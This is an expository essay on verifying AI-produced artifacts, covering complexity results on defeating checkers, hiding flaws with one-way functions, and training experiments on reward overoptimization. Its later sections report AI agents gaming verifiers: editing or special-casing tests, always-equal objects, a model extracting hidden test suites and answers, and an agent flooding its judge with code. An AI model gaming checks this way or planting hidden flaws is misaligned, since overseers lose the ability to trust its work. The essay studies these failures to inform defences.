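Yao's edge cases, like the jailbreaks that Young cites, are also inputs to a deployed system. A system that searches for such inputs makes rare flaws more dangerous, but it doesn't make them harder for a checker to find. To make flaws harder to find, the producer has to choose the artifact with the checker in mind.

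Yao also claims that the safe settings of a ReLU network's parameters have zero volume, but the proof fails. Yao measures safety by a margin that changes continuously with the parameters, so a network that exceeds the required margin stays safe under any small enough change to them. The safe settings around that network therefore have nonzero volume. The proof that verification is coNP-complete is standard and correct.

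### Using a checker to find its own errors

Suppose a checker reads a formula and answers "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" in polynomial time. If P differs from NP, the checker is wrong about some formulas, but a producer that tried every formula of a given length would need exponential time to find one. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, give a much faster procedure. It takes the checker's code and produces at most three formulas, and for infinitely many lengths the checker is wrong about at least one of them.

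The procedure starts by using the checker's answers to search for a solution. If the checker calls a formula satisfiable, the procedure sets the first variable to 0 and then to 1, and asks the checker about both resulting formulas. It continues with one that the checker calls satisfiable and sets the next variable the same way. A formula with 100 variables takes at most 201 questions. The procedure ends with a complete assignment, which it can test.

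The checker's answers may contradict each other during the search. The four clauses used earlier to explain CDCL, (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or c) and (not a or not c), have no solution. Suppose a faulty checker calls them satisfiable. Setting a to 0 leaves (b) and (not b), and setting a to 1 leaves (c) and (not c). If the checker calls both of these unsatisfiable, its three answers can't all be right, because any solution to the whole formula would also solve one of the halves. The procedure can output all three formulas without identifying which answer is wrong. If the search instead reaches a complete assignment that fails the test, the checker has called a plainly false formula satisfiable, and the procedure can output just that formula.

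This search never reports a solution it doesn't have, so it can go wrong only by missing one. That makes it possible to write a formula about the checker's own errors. For a given length n, consider this claim:

There is a formula x of length n, and an assignment that satisfies x, but the search finds no solution to x.

Anyone who has x and the assignment can confirm the claim quickly, by testing the assignment and running the search. The claim is therefore in NP, and Cook's construction turns it into an ordinary formula, which we can call E(n). Its variables describe x, the assignment and every step of the search, including the checker's computation. (The claim has to be about the search, not the checker's bare answers. A checker that called everything satisfiable would err only on unsatisfiable formulas, and there is no known short proof of that kind of error.)

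Now suppose the search does miss a solution at length n, so that E(n) is satisfiable, and run the search on E(n) itself. One of three things happens:

1. The checker contradicts itself, and the procedure outputs the formulas involved.
2. The checker calls E(n) unsatisfiable. This is wrong, so the procedure outputs E(n).
3. The search finds a solution to E(n), which spells out a formula x and an assignment that satisfies it. The procedure then runs the search on x, where it is bound to fail. Either the checker calls x unsatisfiable, which is wrong, or it contradicts itself and the procedure outputs the formulas involved.

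### How often does the checker err?

The theorem can also be stated in terms of probability. A distribution over formulas is samplable if a randomized polynomial-time program can generate it. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that any distribution in nature should arguably be samplable. An AI system's outputs fit the definition of samplable well, since a program generates them.

If P differs from NP, then for every polynomial-time checker there is a samplable distribution on which the checker errs with probability at least 1/6 at infinitely many input lengths. The bound is 1/6 because the procedure, when run for two different values of n, can yield up to six formulas of the same length, and the producer picks one at random.

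For checkers that make random choices, Gutfreund and colleagues prove an error rate of just over 3%. *Improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* (Vereshchagin, 2011) raises this to just under a third, assuming that randomized polynomial-time programs can't solve every problem in NP. If the checker has to return a satisfying assignment, as a checker that reports flaws does, the error rate can be brought close to 100%. Vereshchagin also proved this, but withdrew the claim to novelty after learning that Gutfreund had published it in 2006.

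In these results the distribution depends on the checker, so the theorem doesn't provide one producer that defeats every checker. If the approver switches to a new checker, the producer has to start again. But the theorem does show that a checker can work well on every samplable distribution only if it also works in the worst case, so an approver can't expect one good heuristic to work against every producer.

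Gutfreund and colleagues also construct a single distribution on which every polynomial-time checker makes errors. The generator picks a program at random from a slowly growing list of all programs, runs it for a limited time and outputs whatever it prints. For any checker, the list eventually includes a program that generates inputs the checker gets wrong. But the generator needs slightly more than polynomial time, and the error rate the theorem guarantees shrinks toward zero as the list grows.

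### What the theorem means under each timeout rule

The theorem is about checkers that always answer yes or no. A real checker may time out, so we have to combine it with the approver's rule for timeouts before applying the theorem. As before, each formula stands for a circuit that should always output 0, so a solution to the formula is a flaw in the circuit.

Suppose first that the approver rejects an artifact when the checker reports a flaw and approves it otherwise. Each reported flaw comes with an input that confirms it, so every error is a false approval.

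This rule also simplifies the procedure, leaving the producer with one formula to submit instead of three. The checker already returns solutions, so there is no need to set the variables one at a time, and E(n) only needs to encode the statement that some satisfiable formula of length n makes the checker fail to find a solution. If the checker solves E(n), the solution encodes a flawed artifact that the approver will approve, along with its flaw. If the checker doesn't solve E(n), the approver will approve E(n), which is itself flawed.

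If the approver approves an artifact only when the checker proves that it has no flaw, and the proofs are sound, then every error is a false rejection. A sound checker never calls a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, so the procedure can succeed only by finding a contradiction in which the checker times out on a formula but refutes both of its halves. (The other kind of contradiction would require a checker that can't evaluate a formula with no variables left.) Since both halves are unsatisfiable, the whole formula is too, and the approver has rejected a correct artifact.

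The approver could avoid the problem with this particular artifact by checking its two halves separately. But a checker that always does this is a new checker, and the theorem applies to it too.

Under this rule an adversarial producer can only waste the approver's time, although enough false rejections might create pressure to relax the rule.

### Why this attack is impractical

The theorem guarantees errors at infinitely many lengths, but it doesn't identify those lengths, and they could be very far apart. At any other length, the procedure may output formulas that the checker handles correctly. Gutfreund and colleagues point out that nobody can be sure whether the checker has made an error, because confirming one would require knowing whether the formula is satisfiable.

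The generator also needs much more time than the checker. Suppose a checker takes n³ steps on a formula of n symbols. For 1,000 symbols that is a billion steps, so Cook's construction uses at least a billion variables to describe the run. Running the checker on the resulting formula would take at least 10^27 steps, or more than 30 years at a billion billion steps per second.

The problem is worse with real solvers. A solver that runs for an hour executes roughly ten trillion instructions, and a formula describing that run would have at least that many variables. The solver couldn't read the formula in an hour, so the check would time out. In theory, this would fool an approver who approved timeouts, but in practice anyone would notice an artifact ten million times larger than a million-variable formula.

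E(n) is also not a useful artifact. The producer could attach it to something useful, for example by designing an adder that gives a wrong sum whenever some extra inputs encode a solution to E(n). But the approver could reasonably ask why an adder contains a description of the checker.

The procedure needs the checker's code, because E(n) describes how the checker computes. Keeping the code secret may help, but it isn't a complete defense. Gutfreund and colleagues report that in 2006 Albert Atserias showed how to generate hard formulas for a checker that is a small circuit by using only its answers.

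### Planting a flaw that the producer knows

A producer that wants to exploit a flaw later has to know which input triggers it, and the procedure for yes-or-no checkers doesn't guarantee that knowledge. Gutfreund and colleagues therefore asked for a "dream-breaker", a procedure that outputs a satisfiable formula on which the checker fails and a solution to that formula.

*Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions* (Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan, 2009) constructs a producer that finds hard instances for checkers that search for solutions, assuming only that P differs from NP. The difficult case is when the checker fails to solve the formula E(n), because the producer then doesn't have the solution either. The paper modifies the formulas so that, after such a failure, the formulas for larger lengths stay satisfiable. Eventually either the checker solves one of them, which reveals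 a solution, or they become large enough for the producer to assemble a solution from the smaller ones.

The method also extends to all checkers that run within a fixed polynomial time limit, under the slightly stronger assumption that randomized programs can't solve NP problems quickly. The producer still needs more time than the checkers, but that could easily be realistic, since a company may spend months of computing on an AI system while an approver spends an hour on each check. The guarantee covers only checkers within the time limit, so somebody who keeps looking after deployment may still find the flaw.

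To hide a flaw from people who have more computing time than it does, a producer needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. With a one-way function f, the producer can pick a secret input s, compute f(s), and write a program that misbehaves only when f(input) equals that value. Finding the flaw then means inverting f. Legitimate programs make similar comparisons when they check passwords, so the code needn't look suspicious. An approver who requires a proof would still reject the program, because no sound checker can prove it correct.

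Yao uses a related construction to argue that hidden flaws survive any attempt to align a system. That theorem depends on cryptographic assumptions, which are stronger than P ≠ NP.

### Five possible worlds

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* describes five worlds consistent with what we know, which differ in how hard NP problems are and in what cryptography is possible. The table's last column applies them to a producer whose checkers have more time than it does.

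| World | What is true there | What the producer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | NP problems are easy even in the worst case | nothing, since every check finishes quickly |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | very little, since hard artifacts are themselves hard to find |
| Pessiland | some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | submit artifacts that time out, but not plant a flaw it knows |
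| Minicrypt | one-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | plant a flaw that only it can find |
| Cryptomania | public-key cryptography exists | the same as in Minicrypt |

Impagliazzo illustrates these worlds with a story about Professor Grouse, a teacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with problems he can't solve. In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day. This fits the theorem of Gutfreund and colleagues, whose generator also needs more time than the checker. In Pessiland, Grouse can easily find problems that defeat Gauss, but he can't solve them either. In Minicrypt, Grouse also knows the answers and can present them to the class.

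Pessiland offers no hard problems with known answers. A program that generates a formula together with its solution starts from random bits. If a checker can invert the function that turns those bits into the formula, it can recover suitable bits, rerun the generator and read off the solution. The checker needs the generator's code for this, so an approver who can't inspect the AI system would be worse off.

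Pass and Venkitasubramaniam review a result that if NP is hard on average, a program can generate formulas that all have solutions, although no efficient algorithm can find them. This makes Pessiland slightly worse for an approver, because a producer could be certain that its artifact was flawed without knowing the flaw. The producer couldn't trigger the flaw deliberately, but users might still run into it.

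Even in Heuristica, a checker could fail on instances that matter without anyone intending to defeat it. Impagliazzo considers a program that checks whether a circuit computes the right function. It would work on most circuits, but engineers care about the smallest ones, which seem to take exponential time to find, and these could be the rare circuits on which the checker fails.

The time required can also build up when each solved problem leads to the next. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up. If the first problem takes time T to think up and 2T to solve, the second has already taken 3T to think up, so solving it may take another 6T. The total time triples each round, reaching 59,049 times T after ten rounds. It could grow the same way for an AI system that bases each new design on its last verified one.

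Most cryptographers assume that we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, and everyday encryption relies on this assumption. An approver should therefore assume that a capable producer can plant flaws that no checker will find.

### Flaws made from prime numbers

*Hard Instance Generation for SAT* (Horie and Watanabe, 1997) shows how to make such formulas from factoring. The maker multiplies two large primes and writes a formula that is satisfied by numbers a and b with that product. The maker knows the solution but builds the formula from the product alone, so nobody can simply read the primes off it.

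The formula checks only that a × b leaves the right remainder when divided by each of several smaller numbers, which keeps it shorter than writing out the whole multiplication would. By the Chinese remainder theorem, this is enough if no two of the smaller numbers share a prime factor and the product of them all is large enough.

| Size of each prime | Variables with plain multiplication | Variables with remainders |
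|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 7,600 | 5,600 |
| 256 bits | 197,000 | 63,000 |

Horie and Watanabe cite a widespread belief that nobody could factor the product of two 256-bit primes. Researchers factored a number of that size in 1999, but they used specialized number theory rather than a SAT solver, and a producer can choose larger primes. A formula with 63,000 variables is small by industrial standards, so an approver couldn't detect a hidden factoring problem from size alone.

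### Searching for slow inputs

A producer can also search for hard formulas by trial and error. In *Evolving difficult SAT instances thanks to local search*, Bailleux (2010) started with a random formula of 50 variables and 100 clauses and repeatedly replaced one clause with a new random one. Bailleux ran the solver SAT4J after each change and kept the change unless the solver now needed fewer propagations, the steps in which it sets a variable without guessing. After ten million changes, propagations had risen about a hundredfold and guesses about tenfold.

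In another search, Bailleux started with an unsatisfiable formula of 100 variables and 600 clauses, deleted clauses as long as the formula remained unsatisfiable, then replaced clauses one at a time.

| Stage | Clauses | Guesses by SAT4J |
|---|---|---|
| original formula | 600 | 122 |
| after deleting clauses | 280 | 1,572 |
| after replacing clauses | 280 | 2,180 |

The final formula was also harder for CryptoMiniSat, which needed 2,051 guesses instead of 91, so the search hadn't just exploited a quirk of SAT4J. At 2.8 clauses per variable, almost all random formulas are satisfiable, so a producer would be very unlikely to find an unsatisfiable one like this by random sampling.

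These formulas are still tiny, and a modern solver would solve them almost instantly. The search also slows down as it finds harder formulas, because every step runs the solver. If each run took an hour, 100,000 steps would take more than 11 years on one processor. A producer with thousands of processors could still manage such a search, or it could save time by using a model to predict the solver's running time.

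Similar attacks exist outside verification. In 2003 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach described algorithmic-complexity attacks, in which an attacker slows down a program by sending inputs that trigger its worst case. One target is the hash table, which spreads stored items over many slots so that the program can find each one quickly. If the attacker chooses items that all land in the same slot, the program may have to compare each new item with all the earlier ones. Storing 100,000 items can then take about five billion comparisons instead of the usual 100,000 or so steps.

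An approver could randomize a solver's guesses or keep the choice of solver secret, much as programmers randomize how a hash table assigns items to slots so that an attacker can't predict which items will collide. This should help against formulas tuned to one solver, although Bailleux's formula stayed hard when the solver changed. It won't help against large random formulas above the satisfiability threshold, which are hard for every CDCL solver.

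## What happens when outputs are optimized to pass a fixed checker?

A producer that makes more of whatever the checker accepted last time can end up submitting flaws the checker misses, even if it never looks for them. Developers do much the same when they train a language model on its own answers that pass a test, a common way to improve models at mathematics and programming.

### Selection without intent

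As a made-up example, suppose 1% of a producer's artifacts are correct, 98% have ordinary flaws and 1% have flaws that are hard to find. The approver accepts an artifact unless the checker reports a flaw. The producer then makes a new batch with the same mix as the accepted artifacts, and the same checker examines it.

| Artifacts | Share at the start | Chance of approval | Share of approvals, round 1 | Share of approvals, round 2 |
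|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 1% | 1 | 34.7% | 55.0% |
| ordinary flaws | 98% | 0.01 | 34.0% | 0.5% |
| hard-to-find flaws | 1% | 0.9 | 31.3% | 44.5% |

After one round, about 65% of the approved artifacts are flawed. After a second, 45% are, and nearly 99% of the remaining flaws are the hard kind. The checker's rejection rate falls from 97% in the first round to 37% in the second and 5% in the third. This makes the artifacts look much better than they are, because 42% of those that pass in the third round are flawed.

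Correct artifacts eventually replace those with hard-to-find flaws because they pass the checker slightly more often. But it takes 28 rounds before fewer than 5% of approvals are flawed.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive a similar result for a common training method, in which a model writes several answers to a question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They define J as the chance that a correct answer passes minus the chance that a flawed one does. Flawed answers disappear over training if J is above zero and replace correct ones if it is below zero. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks and added random errors to the rewards, its accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicts. They conclude that as long as J stays positive, a noisy checker slows learning but doesn't change the final outcome.

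That conclusion depends on all flaws having the same chance of passing. Suppose the checker in the example also raises false alarms, so correct artifacts pass only 80% of the time. At the start J is 0.78, which looks very safe. The flawed share of approvals falls to 56% after two rounds, then rises, reaching 91% after 20 rounds. Once the ordinary flaws are gone, the remaining flawed artifacts pass more often than correct ones, so J is negative.

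Now suppose the approver accepts only artifacts that the checker proves correct, and that 1% of drafts are correct but the checker can prove only 0.4% correct. Nothing flawed passes, but the approver rejects 60% of the correct drafts. In the first round, the producer needs about 250 drafts for each approval, compared with 35 under the other rule. In the next round, though, every artifact is of the provable kind, so all of them pass. This happens because the selection that spread hard-to-find flaws under the other rule now favors artifacts that are easy to prove correct.

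Real training doesn't copy accepted outputs exactly, and it can produce kinds of output that weren't in the first batch. The example shows only that drift is possible without malice, and it would take experiments to measure how large the drift is.

### Reward models and resampling

Some of the first careful measurements used reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested how far a developer can raise such a model's score before the answers get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "true" judge. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimized a language model against the small models and scored its answers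 with the large one.

The true score rose at first and then fell. One way of optimizing was to write n answers and keep the one that the small reward model scored highest. The true score then followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, where d is about 2.4, and then tested it up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2.

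Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, produced a similar rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Simple random error alone can't explain the fall in the true score. If the measured score were the true score plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves of equal width, the true score would rise, on average, by half as much as the measured score. Gao and colleagues point out that the true score would then never decline.

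Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied selection without any training, where a model writes programs until one passes the tests. They used the ordinary tests from two sets of small programming tasks as the checker, and much more thorough tests to decide which programs were really correct.

On any one task, more drafts raise the chance that something passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. In the worked example, a producer that kept drawing from its original mix would stay at the first round's 35%, however many drafts it wrote. Across many tasks, results can get worse with more attempts, because the tasks still unsolved after several tries are mostly hard ones, on which a passing program is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit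 was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing is free.

In these tests, a larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports what sounds like the opposite trend but calls it a replication. On one of the same sets of tasks, the share of wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

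Both trends can hold, because the share of passing programs that are wrong is different from the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, but only 3% of the strong model's. The strong model is still the better choice, but the same tests catch a much smaller share of its mistakes. An approver therefore has to remeasure a checker's error rate when the model changes.

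### Training against weak tests

Resampling leaves the model unchanged, so it can't show whether training makes false approvals more common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this in a preregistered experiment. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps on the same 250 programming tasks. Rewards for one copy came from the original tests, about three per task, and rewards for the other came from about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang ran the comparison with five random seeds and repeated it with two other small models.

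About 15% of the rewarded programs from the copy trained with weak tests failed the larger test set, and this share barely changed during training. An audit found that roughly half of these programs were wrong, while most of the others failed because of faults in the larger tests. On new tasks, the two copies differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, so Zhang suggests that the weak tests selected existing errors rather than introducing new ones.

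This result fits the worked example better than it may seem to, because a wrong program that passes a fixed set of tests passes them every time, just as a correct program does. Training rewards both equally, so their ratio should stay about the same. Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer training.

Other training runs have ended much worse. In *hacktrace* (2026), seven of ten runs with the same settings but different random seeds ended with pass rates of at least 90% on the visible tests but only 1.7% on all the tests. Two collapsed and passed nothing, and one didn't cheat but rarely passed. A large gap between visible and hidden tests isn't proof of cheating, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes, because an honest mistake can also pass the visible tests. If the approver relies on those tests, such a mistake still leads to a false approval.

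*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which training lowered the true score. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that decided the outcome. Because only 124,416 requests were possible, a program could work out exactly which features mattered and score every explanation. The researchers trained the model for 150 steps with this exact score, and separately with several flawed versions of it. Before training, the model's true score was 0.73.

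| What the reward measured | Final score under that reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| the exact score | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| whether the named features were enough to settle the decision | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| whether the explanation included the features that mattered | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| whether the decision was right | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The rewards in the second and third rows had no penalty for naming too many features, so the model padded its explanations. In one, it named eight features where three were enough. The model learned almost nothing from the reward in the last row, because nearly every answer already contained the right decision, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no signal.

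Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had tested these rewards on pairs of explanations. The "enough to settle the decision" reward scored the worse explanation higher only about 21% of the time, yet training on it made the explanations worse. A checker can therefore be right much more often than chance and still make outputs worse, if its mistakes all favor something the model can easily do more of. Explanations got worse by varying amounts in all ten repeat runs with this reward, although in three of them the decline was within the range of chance.

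Errors that didn't change the ranking of explanations were harmless. One flawed version of the score didn't distinguish between several closely related features, but training on it still raised the true score to between 0.81 and 0.84.

Commercial models show related behavior. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles that asked for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". GPT-5 and other models trained with automatically checked rewards tended to list the answer for each train instead. The checker accepted the lists because it tested only whether the output gave the right answers for those trains. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which weren't trained this way, didn't use the shortcut.

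### When the model can reach the tests

The models in Zhang's experiment had to write programs that passed the tests, but an agent working in a real code repository can often read and edit the tests too. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents take advantage of this. It changed the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions and told the agents that the instructions took priority, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

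On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed the tests 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9% of the time. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote objects that compare as equal to anything, counted the test's calls to a function to return different answers, or added a special case for the tested input.

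The setting affected these rates as much as the model did. On short problems with contradictory tests, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the larger tasks, letting the agent stop and ask for human help cut it from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, which was almost guaranteed because an agent that can't see a wrong test can pass it only by luck. Hiding them also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

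Hiding tests helps only if the agent can't find them. When the research organization METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret test suite. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

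METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores the cheating.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
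| left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The usual rule is the most sensible of the three, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the rule only handles cheating that METR detects. Any undetected cheating would count as success and make even the 11.3-hour figure too high.

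### A gap in the checker or a hard question?

A checker can miss a flaw because it has a gap, such as a bug or a missing test, in which case a better checker might catch the flaw at once. Or the question may be too hard to settle within the budget, so the checker times out and the approver accepts the artifact anyway. Only the second kind of failure involves coNP-hardness. An approver can often tell the two apart by running the same checker for much longer, since extra time may settle a hard question but doesn't fix a gap.

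Almost all the evidence so far is about gaps in the checker. In Zhang's experiment, about a hundred more tests were enough to expose the wrong programs. Arunkumar and colleagues could compute the exact score for every explanation, so the padding wasn't hard to detect. A reviewer also doesn't need a solver to see that an agent has edited a test file.

Proof checkers have gaps too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let one command report success without a properly checked proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, contained this error. Lean's community has since released a stricter checker that accepts only a short list of axioms and forbids some risky shortcuts. The paper predicts that AI provers "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward".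 Zhang's flat results suggest that "any" is too strong, at least for small models and short training, but an approver who accepts only proofs should still take the warning seriously.

There is much less evidence that training moves outputs toward questions that are hard to decide. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports the closest case. An agent trained with the benchmark's automatic checker as its reward learned to insert strings of increasingly complex code into its answers to search tasks. These strings overwhelmed the language model that judged part of each answer, and it accepted wrong answers.

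The outputs became harder to judge because training rewarded that. But the judge gave wrong answers instead of timing out, and the developers fixed this by adding a simple check of the answer's style. So the underlying question was probably not hard, and this case is closer to a gap in the checker.

The other experiments were poorly suited to detecting this kind of drift because their checkers were tests or scoring models rather than solvers that can time out. A direct experiment would train two copies of a model against a solver with a fixed time limit, rewarding timeouts for only one copy. If the worked example is a good guide, that copy should produce more timeouts as artifacts with detectable flaws disappear. The timeout rate should then level off, because a timeout and a proof earn the same reward. It could keep rising if the developer also rewarded something that makes checking harder,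 such as compact circuits.

### Would a different checker help?

An approver could switch checkers or keep one in reserve that the producer never trains against. In *SpecBench* (2026), for example, strong and weak coding agents both pass nearly all the visible tests, and only held-out tests distinguish them. Stronger models have a smaller gap between visible and held-out results, but none eliminates it.

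A new checker helps more if it catches flaws that the old one misses. After two rounds of the worked example, 45% of approved artifacts are flawed. A new checker that catches 90% of the hard-to-find flaws would reduce this to about 7%, while one that catches only 10% of them, as the old one does, would reduce it to 42%. Iyengar found that language-model judges miss many of the same errors. Of about 11,000 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

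A reserve checker also becomes less reliable with use. If a company discards every model that does badly on it, the company is selecting for models that pass it, even if no model trains on its results. The approver can slow this by using the reserve checker rarely and revealing only whether a batch passed.

Developers can also look for a checker's gaps before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, which means feeding the checker many generated outputs to find wrong ones that it accepts. Zhang used a simpler method, drawing 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running both sets of tests on them. On tasks where this revealed a wrong approval, 46% of the programs rewarded in training failed the larger tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks. This method takes little enough compute to use every time, but it can find only the errors that the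 untrained model already makes.

Larger budgets have mixed effects. In the worked example, raising the chance of catching a hard-to-find flaw from 10% to 50% reduces the flawed share only from 65% to 60% after one round, because ordinary flaws still make up much of that share. After two rounds, the same increase reduces the flawed share from 45% to 21%.

But the same checker doesn't always catch more flaws when it is given more compute. In Iyengar's study, the judges accepted 51% of the wrong mathematics answers with one call and 53% with a majority vote over nine calls. On a set of difficult science questions with 64 drafts each, using nine calls instead of one raised the share of correct final answers by 4.8 percentage points. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models and more training data improved the true score, although it could still fall under enough optimization. When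 a solver's running time grows exponentially, as on random formulas, more compute lets it handle only slightly larger instances.

The remaining option is to train the producer to make artifacts that are easy to check. An approver who accepts only proofs already encourages this, and a developer can speed it up by rewarding partial progress. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes Goedel-Code-Prover, which breaks a claim about a program into smaller claims and proves them in Lean. Its developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model first on examples of such proofs and then with rewards from the Lean checker. For Dafny programs, a developer could similarly base the reward on how many of the required conditions remain unproved.

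This makes selection work in the approver's favor, but it also rewards weak specifications, such as the missing ensures clauses in the Dafny programs that Vempaty and colleagues examined. *ExVerus* (2026) found that many tasks in a collection of programs for testing proof repair had conditions that are always true. It filtered out these tasks by having a language model judge each program five times and taking the majority vote, but a producer trained against such a filter could learn to get past it. A separately written specification that the producer can't change removes this incentive.

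## Does tolerating rare failures avoid the hardness?

An approver who can't get a proof could settle for the weaker claim that the artifact fails on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from a known distribution. Random tests can support this claim for an artifact of any complexity, as long as ε isn't too small. This avoids the coNP-hardness because the approver no longer has to rule out every flaw. But the weaker claim doesn't protect against someone who chooses the inputs, and it may stop being true when the artifact's users change.

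### How many tests does it take?

Suppose the artifact fails on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Then N independent random tests all pass with probability below (1 − ε)^N. For 95% confidence, the approver wants this to be at most 5%:

(1 − ε)^N ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small ε, ln(1 − ε) is about −ε. With ε = 0.01, the approver needs 299 tests without a failure. With ε = 10^−9, the approver needs about three billion, which take 35 days at a thousand tests per second or 95 years at one per second.

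The number of tests doesn't depend on the artifact's complexity. A circuit with 2^128 possible inputs needs the same 299 tests as one with 2^20, just as a poll of a large country needs no more people than a poll of a small one. A complicated artifact may still take longer to run, and somebody has to be able to judge each output.

The 95% describes the testing procedure, not any particular artifact. An artifact with a failure rate slightly above ε still passes about one time in 20, so a producer that submits 20 of them can expect about one approval. To keep the chance of approving any of 1,000 such artifacts below 5%, the approver needs about 990 fresh tests per artifact at ε = 0.01. Reducing the chance of a wrong approval therefore takes far fewer extra tests than reducing ε by the same factor.

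The approver also has to accept some flaws. The XOR circuit from the first section fails on only one pair of 64-bit words, so its failure rate is below any ε that anyone would choose, but approving it is still a false approval.

### When the inputs change

The claim concerns typical inputs to the artifact, so it depends on who uses it. Suppose 0.5% of the test inputs for a translation program are in Welsh, and the program fails on all of those and on nothing else. Its failure rate is within a limit of 1%, and it has a 22% chance of passing all 299 tests. If a Welsh school then uses the program only on Welsh text, it fails every time, which is 200 times the original failure rate. In general, if no input is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate can grow at most k-fold.

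An adversary can make k enormous. If the producer hides a flaw behind a secret 128-bit input, no realistic number of random tests will find it.

Yao proves that for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all and still fails on another input. This matters more when the producer knows the tests in advance, because its system can then pass them and fail on everything else. If the approver instead draws the tests from a distribution after the producer submits the system, only a system that rarely fails on that distribution is likely to pass.

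A system could also behave well only during testing, as Yao warns. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* similarly describes alignment as a problem of how models behave on inputs unlike their training data. The 3/ε rule gives no protection if the system can tell a test from real use.

### Does coNP-hardness return for small ε?

Yao claims that verification stays coNP-complete even when the approver tolerates a small error rate. The proof turns a formula with m variables into a system that is unsafe on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. If the formula is a tautology, the error rate is 0. Otherwise at least one of the 2^m inputs is unsafe, so the rate is at least 2^(−m).

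The theorem requires ε to be smaller than 2^(−m). No system of this kind has an error rate between 0 and 2^(−m), so checking that the error rate is at most ε is the same as checking that it is exactly 0, which is the original problem. With 20 variables, for example, there are about a million inputs, so even one failing input exceeds a tolerance of one in two million.

Yao then argues that high-stakes uses need an error rate of 10^−9, which "falls squarely within this intractable region for any sufficiently complex system". This is backwards, because more complex systems fall further outside the theorem. It covers that tolerance only for systems with at most 29 input bits, since 2^(−30) is already less than 10^−9. Such a system has at most 537 million possible inputs, and an approver could try them all with fewer tests than the three billion random ones.

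Yao also states a general theorem that certain impossibility results for zero error hold for every positive ε. Its proof relies on the claim that every system meeting a loose limit also meets a stricter one, but only the converse is true.

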